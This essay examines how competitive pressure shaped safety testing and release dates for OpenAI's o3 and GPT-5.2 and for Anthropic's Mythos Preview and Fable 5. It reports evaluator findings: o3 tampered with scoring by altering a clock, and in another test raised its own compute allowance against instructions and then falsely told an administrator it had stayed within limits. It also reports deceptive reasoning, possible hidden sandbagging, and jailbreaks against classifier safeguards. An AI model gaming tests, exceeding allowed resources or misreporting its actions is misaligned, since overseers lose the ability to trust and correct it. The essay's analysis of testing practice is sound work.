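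Extra staff and computers don't speed up every test, though. They let a company run a thousand hacking challenges at once, but a survey that follows up with people a week later still takes at least a week. If OpenAI had only days to test o3, it could have run many automated tests but hardly any slow ones, however much it spent.

### How long outside testers had

Some outside evaluators publish their terms of access, which helps in checking the newspaper's account. The most informative is METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the OpenAI models it has tested in partnership with the company.

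| Model | Date of METR's report | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | About ten days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | An earlier checkpoint, one week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Earlier checkpoints, with 15 days of work |

In the first of these evaluations, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did no better on METR's tasks than the best public models, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Small changes to the software around the model had improved its results substantially, and many of its failures looked fixable, but METR ran out of time to make more improvements. METR noted that it had even less time to test GPT-4.5 and used an older checkpoint.

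By comparison, 15 days for o3 was an improvement. It was also longer than the "days" reported by the Financial Times, so the newspaper's sources cannot have been describing every tester. OpenAI disclosed METR's access in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It also gave the American and British governments' AI institutes early access, and said it had given outside assessors the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. But METR's findings concerned the earlier checkpoints, so either it received the final versions late or it did most of its work before they existed.

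METR still found that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, a longer task length than METR had projected from earlier models. The model also cheated in about 1 per cent of attempts. When asked in one exercise to make a computer program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the clock so that the program seemed implausibly fast. Apollo Research found that in a simulated job, o3 raised its own computing allowance from 100 credits to 500 against instructions and later falsely told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit.

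Short tests can therefore catch some serious faults. METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance, however long the test lasts. For instance, a model's answers might not reveal that it had deliberately done badly in a test. To detect this, evaluators would probably need to examine the model's internal reasoning, so they were limited by a lack of access as well as a lack of time.

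### The case for shorter tests

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and his case is better than one would think from the headlines.

Automation is the most obvious part of it. OpenAI tests many checkpoints during training, so by the end it has a record of how dangerous the model is becoming. It decides beforehand which scores count as a warning, so the results are quick to read. For o3, it ran these tests throughout training and again on the launch candidates. A few days of final testing after months of automated tests is very different from a few days of testing in total. The earlier results remain useful if the checkpoints are almost identical to the released models, as OpenAI says they are.

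Experience also shortens testing. GPT-4's testers had to work out which dangers to look for and write many of the tests from scratch. Testers of o3 already had questions, scoring methods and several earlier models to compare it with. OpenAI argued in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, so each release might be a smaller step than GPT-4 was. If that is right, the first model of a new generation should be tested at length, and later ones can be tested more quickly.

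METR's result counts against this argument for o3. Experience with earlier models is least reliable for a model that exceeds the projections based on them. The GPT-4o card also gives some reason to be careful about checkpoints, since the early and released versions differed by 15 percentage points in how often they refused to identify speakers. But those versions may have been months apart, and a model's behavior is easier to change than its capabilities. Still, OpenAI could support its claim of "nearly identical" with numbers.

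The remaining argument is that a company should match its testing effort to the risk. It should not spend six months on a model that has no realistic prospect of being dangerous when the same experts could be preparing for one that does. This argument works well for GPT-4o, which was far from every threshold that would have stopped its release, but much less well for o3. Given 12 attempts at each task, o3 solved 89 per cent of OpenAI's high-school hacking challenges, 68 per cent of the college ones and 59 per cent of the professional ones. GPT-4o had solved 19, 0 and 1 per cent. The test set had changed, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large. OpenAI judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold in all areas, but wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats.

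A small error matters much more near a threshold. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the threshold is a score of 50 and a hurried test underestimates a model's ability by five points. A model that scores 20 is below the threshold either way, but one that scores 47 should have scored 52, and the company will release it without the safeguards it would otherwise have required. The direction of the error is also predictable, since OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do.

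OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about fine-tuning. It used custom training to build a "helpful-only" version of o3, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide the model's knowledge. Testing this version shows what o3 can answer when it doesn't refuse, but a determined group might get more out of it by training it on specialized biological material.

After o3, OpenAI's effort did rise with the risk. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Heidecke expected some of o3's successors to reach the High threshold, and that the company said it was increasing its safety testing as a result. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. It still gave the assessors early checkpoints, but it also supplied versions with fewer safeguards. The timing weakens OpenAI's defence,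 because it had already written in the card released with o3 that its models were on the cusp of the High threshold, so by its own account the extra effort was due by then.

### Data that would settle the dispute

The number of days is a poor measure of how good the tests were, since a week with 50 experts may be better than two months with three. To show that the shorter testing was not weaker, OpenAI would need to publish how many hours people spent on each test, which tests it had dropped since the previous model, and when each outside group received which checkpoint. It could quickly address the complaint about checkpoints by running the same automated tests on the checkpoint and the released model and publishing both sets of scores. In the o3 card, OpenAI instead grouped the results of image tests that red teamers had run on several checkpoints.

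The dates on which testers found each fault would also help show whether they had enough time. If they found nearly all the faults in the first three days and none in the last two, another week would probably have added little. If they were still finding new faults on the last day, they stopped too early. METR's experience with o1-preview was like this.

Companies could also estimate how many faults their testers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two teams who test a model separately. If one team finds 12 serious faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 6 = 20$. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still hidden. This is better than having no estimate, though it will be too low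 if both teams look in the same obvious places.

The most direct check would be to give a team several months with a model after its release and count the dangerous capabilities that the original tests missed. Faults found by the public are a cruder substitute, such as the flattery of users that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. But the capabilities that the Preparedness Framework covers are rare and catastrophic, so the absence of a disaster after launch is very weak evidence that the tests were good.

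In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each area and its reasons for deploying a model, but not how long the tests took. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained to the Financial Times that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that "they're all in a rush". Without figures for the length of the tests, the fairest conclusion is that OpenAI certainly shortened some of them, which probably mattered little for GPT-4o but could have mattered for o3.

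### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

OpenAI published this framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report. The next day it released o3, the first model to launch under the new rules. One change was the removal of persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. That argument is reasonable, but persuasion was also one of the slowest things to test, because it required surveys of people.

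Another change attracted more attention: a clause that lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Critics of racing had long suspected that companies would relax their standards to match their rivals, and the clause allowed OpenAI to do so.

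The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience honest users. Besides confirming the facts and announcing the change, OpenAI must keep the overall risk from rising meaningfully, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is more protective. The adjustment applies only to the area of danger in question, so a rival's carelessness about biology would not justify weaker protection against hacking.

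The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. Suppose that 40 groups would misuse the rival's model whatever OpenAI does. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards and ten of them switch to its model, the total is still 40 and the condition is met. But if OpenAI's model is easier to use, and five more groups succeed with it who would have failed with the rival's, the total rises to 45 and the condition is not met. OpenAI would have to estimate these numbers even though the groups are trying to hide, and while it had a commercial interest in a low estimate.

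Staying more protective than the rival is easier to check but may demand very little. If the rival has almost no safeguards, a company can have better ones that are still poor. But the clause cannot start a race to the bottom by itself. Two companies with the same clause and equally strong safeguards could not use each other to justify weakening them, because neither would be less protective than the other. A third company with lower standards would have to start the process, and the other two would still have to stay more protective than that company, which limits how far they could lower their own safeguards. Anthropic made a comparable change to its own policy in 2026 and has faced much the same problem of how much to give up when others do not.

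A rival's conduct can also influence OpenAI without the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has promised a public announcement if it formally adjusts its requirements. If the group instead judged the safeguards sufficient because similar models were already available, it is not clear that OpenAI would have to disclose that a competitor had affected the decision.

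None of this explains the short tests of o3. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, but OpenAI must still test the model and report what it can do. Since o3 fell below the High threshold, OpenAI had no required safeguards to lower. The clause would matter if a later model crossed the threshold and a rival had already launched. Building strong enough safeguards might take months, and the clause would let OpenAI release sooner with weaker ones.

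## GPT-5.2, December 2025: a launch reportedly moved forward

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and just over three weeks after Google released a strong competitor, Gemini 3 Pro. Between the Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 releases, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, as Google's leaders had done over ChatGPT three years earlier. Before the launch, a journalist reported that OpenAI had moved it forward from later in December because of competition. OpenAI's executives denied that the model was a response to Google.

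| Date in 2025 | Event | Days before GPT-5.2's release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 126 |
| 31 August | GPT-5.2's knowledge of the world ends | 102 |
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | 29 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 1 December | Altman declares a code red | 10 |
| 9 December | Reported target date for GPT-5.2 | 2 |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 0 |

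### The memo and the target date

Altman declared the code red in a memo to staff, which The Information first reported. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." He wanted the chatbot to become faster, more reliable and more personal, according to the AP, and he postponed other work to free people for this. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, so it had a financial reason not to fall behind.

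In the same memo, Altman said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. So OpenAI already expected to launch in the second week of December when he declared the code red. The extra staff and computing power that the memo freed are very unlikely to explain that date, but OpenAI could have chosen it in response to Gemini 3, which had been out for 13 days.

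Warren's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, published in The Verge on 5 December, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the release forward because of pressure from competitors. His sources said that the model was ready and that OpenAI had earmarked 9 December for the launch. OpenAI did not respond in time for publication.

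Warren's sources are unnamed, but they gave him the model's name and a date only two days off, so they probably had access to the schedule. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* also reports that the launch was moved up from later in the month, though it may have been repeating The Verge's report. Warren added that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements. If the original date was tentative, moving it was a smaller decision than it sounds.

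### Employees who wanted more time

The claim that OpenAI refused some employees' request for a delay seems to have first appeared in The Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposted the article on 9 December, two days before the launch. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that executives had overruled employees who wanted to push back the release so that the company had "more time to make it better".

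This probably means the employees were worried about quality. The reporters mentioned the request just after describing the executives' hopes of winning over programmers and business customers, and did not connect it with safety tests or a dangerous ability. They also did not say how many employees asked, what their jobs were or how long a delay they wanted. Some employees may have thought that making the model better included reducing harmful answers, but nobody has reported that. With GPT-4o, by contrast, members of the safety team complained about the time allowed for safety tests.

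The request suggests that OpenAI could have launched later. Warren's sources called the model ready, and these employees thought it could still improve, as nearly any model can at launch. Three weeks after a competitor had overtaken OpenAI, its executives had to decide how much improvement was worth waiting for.

### OpenAI's answers

On launch day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 "for many months". She said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that she denied rushing the release and said that OpenAI works on several models at once.

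Her account of the development is believable, since nobody could have built the model in the ten days after the memo. Kahn points out that OpenAI must have completed it before the code red, because companies such as Notion, Box and Shopify had been trying it for "several weeks".

But a company that has spent months on a model can still choose which week to release it. Even if OpenAI had planned to launch on the last day of December, it would have moved the date by only 20 days. If the work took six months (an invented figure), that is about a ninth of the total. Simo could therefore be right about how long the model took to build even if competition decided when it came out, as Warren's sources say.

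OpenAI executives also told reporters that it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3. This is probably true of the model, but if they also meant the release date, they were contradicting the sources for Warren's report in The Verge. In the remarks that Kahn and Axios report, no executive says what determined the date or denies that OpenAI had planned a later one.

A week after the launch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company had declared code reds before and described them as a "focusing effort" on one topic, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). The Journal article that Low reposted also mentions two milder "code orange" alerts in 2025, one about ChatGPT's flattery of users and one, in October, about its growth. Chen's answer makes the phrase less dramatic, but it isn't evidence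 about whether OpenAI changed the date.

Altman was more open about the competition. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports his view that a company should focus on a competitive threat and "deal with it quickly". He also said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the threat, as with the rumour about Anthropic in 2022.

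Competition probably brought the launch forward by between a few days and three weeks. The evidence is better than for GPT-4o, where the only claim that the launch was originally planned for a later date comes from a lawsuit. A supporting planning document would make the evidence for GPT-5.2 stronger.

### What OpenAI could learn in 29 days

In *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, Hall noted how much faster OpenAI's releases had become. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 after 97 days, and GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after 29. Under iterative deployment, lessons from the use of GPT-5.1 should have made GPT-5.2 safer, so it matters which lessons OpenAI could have learned in time to apply them to GPT-5.2.

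Anything OpenAI learned from GPT-5.1's users almost certainly came too late for the first and longest stage of GPT-5.2's training. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, gives the model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its knowledge of the world ends, as 31 August, 73 days before GPT-5.1's public release on 12 November. OpenAI might have started this stage after the cut-off, but probably not after GPT-5.1's release, because customers were trying the finished GPT-5.2 within weeks. OpenAI told Kahn that it had improved this stage for GPT-5.2, so some of the model's progress cannot have come from GPT-5.1's users.

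Later training is quicker to change. If "several weeks" means three, the first customers had GPT-5.2 by 20 November, when GPT-5.1 had been public for eight days. OpenAI could still have adjusted the model after that, but it needed to leave time for retraining and testing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that retraining takes a week and testing takes ten days. That leaves 12 of the 29 days between the two launches for spotting a fault and working out its cause. A launch on 22 December would have left 23 days. Bringing a launch forward by 11 days can therefore cut this time almost in half, because retraining and testing take as long as before.

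ChatGPT had enough users to reveal even rare faults that show up in single conversations. It had more than 800 million weekly users, and if a tenth of them had one conversation a week with GPT-5.1, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 80 times a week. But some harms develop slowly. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and according to the Journal, its toll on some heavy users only began to show around the spring of 2025. No company could learn about that sort of harm in either 29 or 40 days.

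OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model, contains some evidence of learning from use. It includes tests built from difficult conversations with real users, chosen because existing models had not handled them well. On conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 68 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 to 92 per cent for that of GPT-5.2. But OpenAI had already recorded GPT-5.1's weakness in this area in that model's system card, so it did not need to release GPT-5.1 to discover it, and it could have started on the improvement before 12 November.

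OpenAI also learned from real use before the launch by trying GPT-5.2 on a sample of ChatGPT's traffic. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and judged it deceptive 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. Examples of deception included inventing a citation and misreporting what a tool had returned.

Safeguards outside the model can change fastest. In testing, OpenAI found that the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused fewer requests for sexualized text. It added protections to ChatGPT itself to address this, and it was starting to introduce software that estimates whether a user is under 18. A company can adjust these safeguards within days, before or after a launch, so OpenAI could easily have applied a lesson from late November to them, but it could not have applied that lesson to the first stage of training until a later model.

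OpenAI said little about learning as a reason for releasing GPT-5.2, so critics cannot fairly accuse it of inventing that rationale afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) says the aim is to "unlock even more economic value for people" through better spreadsheets, presentations and code. The closest thing to a learning aim is a remark in the system card that what OpenAI learns about handling sexual content will inform future releases.

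In his memo, Altman did call for "better use of user signals", such as which of two answers people prefer, but his aim was for OpenAI to lead LM Arena, a public ranking based on such choices. The Journal reports that heavy use of these signals had helped make GPT-4o too flattering, and that some staff had warned beforehand that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says it now balances user feedback with expert review. Altman's instruction came too late to affect GPT-5.2 much, but it shows that what a company learns from users can make the next model more popular without making it safer.

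### The safety tests

The system card shows no sign that OpenAI reduced its safety work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. For hacking and AI research, it based its conclusions on final checkpoints, which addresses one of the complaints about o3. Outside OpenAI, the security company Irregular tested the model on hacking tasks, and Apollo Research ran what OpenAI calls a full evaluation for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming against its developers.

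The gaps OpenAI describes in its safety tests are limited. In the tests of AI research, it used 10 of the 20 papers in PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce published studies, and reported results for 30 of the 75 data science competitions in MLE-Bench. It chose both subsets from tasks with smaller data files, and on each GPT-5.2 scored about as well as an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications, because it had trouble running the other six on its systems. Those six could not have changed the outcome, because under OpenAI's rules a model has to excel on three kinds of hacking test before it can count as "High" risk. GPT-5.2 fell short on a second kind and failed three of nine simulated network attacks on the third.

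The model was also only a modest step up in dangerous capabilities. It was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI had already released. In biology, OpenAI had treated its models as High since GPT-5 and kept the same safeguards, so it did not have to build new ones before the launch. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a long outside review, found no major safety concerns, although one of its sections is headed "Rush Job".

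OpenAI reports the tests it ran but gives no dates or durations for any of them, so readers can't tell whether the testers had enough time to follow up a strange result.

OpenAI also launched the model with faults it knew about. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted attempts to get around its restrictions in 88 per cent of cases, down from 98 per cent for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI blamed some of the drop on errors in the automatic grading and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. When testers asked the reasoning version about a missing image and demanded an answer in a strict format, it made up an answer 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for its predecessor. With looser instructions it did so 54 per cent of the time. These faults were far from catastrophic, and other results improved. But two more weeks might have reduced them, so the employees who asked for a delay may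 well have had good reason.

### Products that the code red delayed

In the same memo, Altman put off work on advertising, health, shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Newser's *Altman* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds autonomous AI agents to the list. The Journal reports that he also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for eight weeks.

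Competition can therefore delay a launch as well as hurry one. A company has limited engineers and computing power, so when it moves them to the product under threat, other products have to wait. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI put off its agents in December 2025 for safety reasons, although the delay could look like caution because agents that act without supervision carry their own risks. Altman expected to end the code red in January, but the pause became permanent for some projects. By August 2026, OpenAI had begun winding down Sora, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026).

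OpenAI gave a different explanation for delaying ChatGPT's "adult mode," which it had promised for December 2025. On the day it launched GPT-5.2, the company said it now expected to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026. Simo told reporters that OpenAI was still working on identifying teenagers without mistaking adults for them. This is a specific safety reason, but OpenAI had just moved staff to other work, so it may also have had fewer people to solve the problem.

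## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, 2026: withholding and release

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever it could not make its models safe enough. Six weeks later, it nonetheless withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy set no threshold for that danger. In June, the company released a related model, Claude Fable 5, but switched it off three days later because of a government order.

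### A promise to pause that depends on the lead

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic first promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a released model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had, the company would first try quick substitutes, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one. If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place.

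The pledge had one exception, in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's competitor clause allows a similar exception.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix about competitors still contains a promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay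 development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the safeguards take six months to build, the nearest rival is five months behind, and Anthropic considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. Anthropic must then wait three months, after which it may release the model with half the work done. This resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Under the appendix, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will also delay release until its own measures at least match theirs.

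Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The federal government had become less interested in regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the later safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

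The policy's main argument is that a careful company that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

A critic can reply that a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close, which is when the new promise lapses. A company that waits only while it is comfortably ahead gives up much less. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, it had tied its hands with a public pledge, then showed that it could withdraw the pledge. Some observers had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they see the new text mostly as more honest.

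Anthropic added some checks. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose in it any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies already pose, the board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These checks make it harder to lower standards quietly, but they don't require the company to postpone a launch. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still lists the appendix on competitors.

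None of these rules dealt specifically with hacking. In the 2025 version, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing, and said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were good at them. Version 3.0 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for hacking. So hacking ability alone did not oblige Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and it did so using a method it had written down almost eleven months earlier. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic made up its reason at the time.

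### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer.

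Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

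This kind of delay can do lasting good even if rivals soon catch up, because once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, no later model can exploit it. By contrast, when Anthropic held back the first Claude, it could at best postpone a race. The benefit depends on how long defenders have. If they fixed 5 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each week (an invented rate), they would have fixed 37 per cent after nine weeks and 74 per cent after half a year. Anthropic wrote that the work might take years.

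Anthropic stated two learning aims that day. It would report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. It would also test new safeguards on a forthcoming, less dangerous Opus model and refine them before using them on anything as capable as Mythos. This is iterative deployment in nearly its literal sense, and the second aim was especially sensible. Security teams at Apple or Microsoft can teach a developer a great deal about finding flaws, but they are unlikely to behave like criminals trying to get round a filter. To learn how its safeguards would hold up against such attempts, Anthropic needed to release a model to the general public, and it could safely do that only with a weaker one.

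Anthropic was vaguer about when it would release a model like Mythos more widely. It said it needed "to make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but its announcement gave no date and no test that the safeguards had to pass. Anthropic was more open about the model itself. *The Deferral Trap* describes the 244-page system card that Anthropic published for a model it did not intend to release.

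In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Willison (2026) said the restriction sounded necessary. Restricted access was also spreading. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarizes a TIME article that cites both Mythos and GPT-Rosalind as examples.

Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to worry that the model might reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific legal authority to block a release, but from then on Anthropic was not the only one deciding how long the restriction lasted. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement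 "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

### Nine weeks to Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company offered a public version after finding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable as a Mythos-class model that it had "made safe for general use". On the same day, it gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

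The main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. All such classifiers miss some dangerous content and block some harmless content. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this safety margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. When the classifiers blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it admitted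 was unpopular.

Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The launch had much more outside testing than most earlier ones, though Anthropic did not state what result would have stopped the release.

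In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. It may have done this because unfinished safeguards were holding up the launch, or because it had already chosen a date and the safeguards were late. Only a planning document could show which.

It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic had learned from its restricted release by then. Anthropic did not describe how the trial of safeguards on an Opus model went in either its statement of 12 June or its post of 30 June. Fable came out almost four weeks before the public report on Glasswing was due, so outsiders had no guarantee of seeing the lessons before the launch they were supposed to inform.

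OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April and announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected defenders, an approach much like Anthropic's. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V4 models, and Transformer reports that testers at FAR.AI found three jailbreaks that made the Pro version comply with nearly all harmful requests. These alternatives weakened the case for holding Fable back. Anthropic made a related argument in its June statement, that Fable's safeguards made its risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". But Anthropic had never announced a date for a public Mythos-class model, so nobody can say that a competitor made it change one.

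### Eighteen days under export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic decided to disable the models for everyone, but it had little choice in practice, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

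The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, the report raised fears in the White House about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same demonstration.

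If Anthropic is right about this, the order protected very little, since a foreign attacker could have used Kimi. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could check the claim. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no comparable technical case.

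Politics may explain some of the severity. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". *AI #173*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that officials phoned Dario Amodei about the jailbreak and complained that he did not take it seriously enough. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government may therefore have issued the order only after persuasion failed.

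On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credits the safeguards Anthropic had added, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* stresses Anthropic's security commitments to the government.

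The main new safeguard was a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. thezvi had argued that no real fix was possible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find its weaknesses. The outcome partly supports him. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, so the classifier probably did more to satisfy officials than to stop attackers. The commitments may have mattered at least as much as the classifier.

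### Government review as an influence on dates

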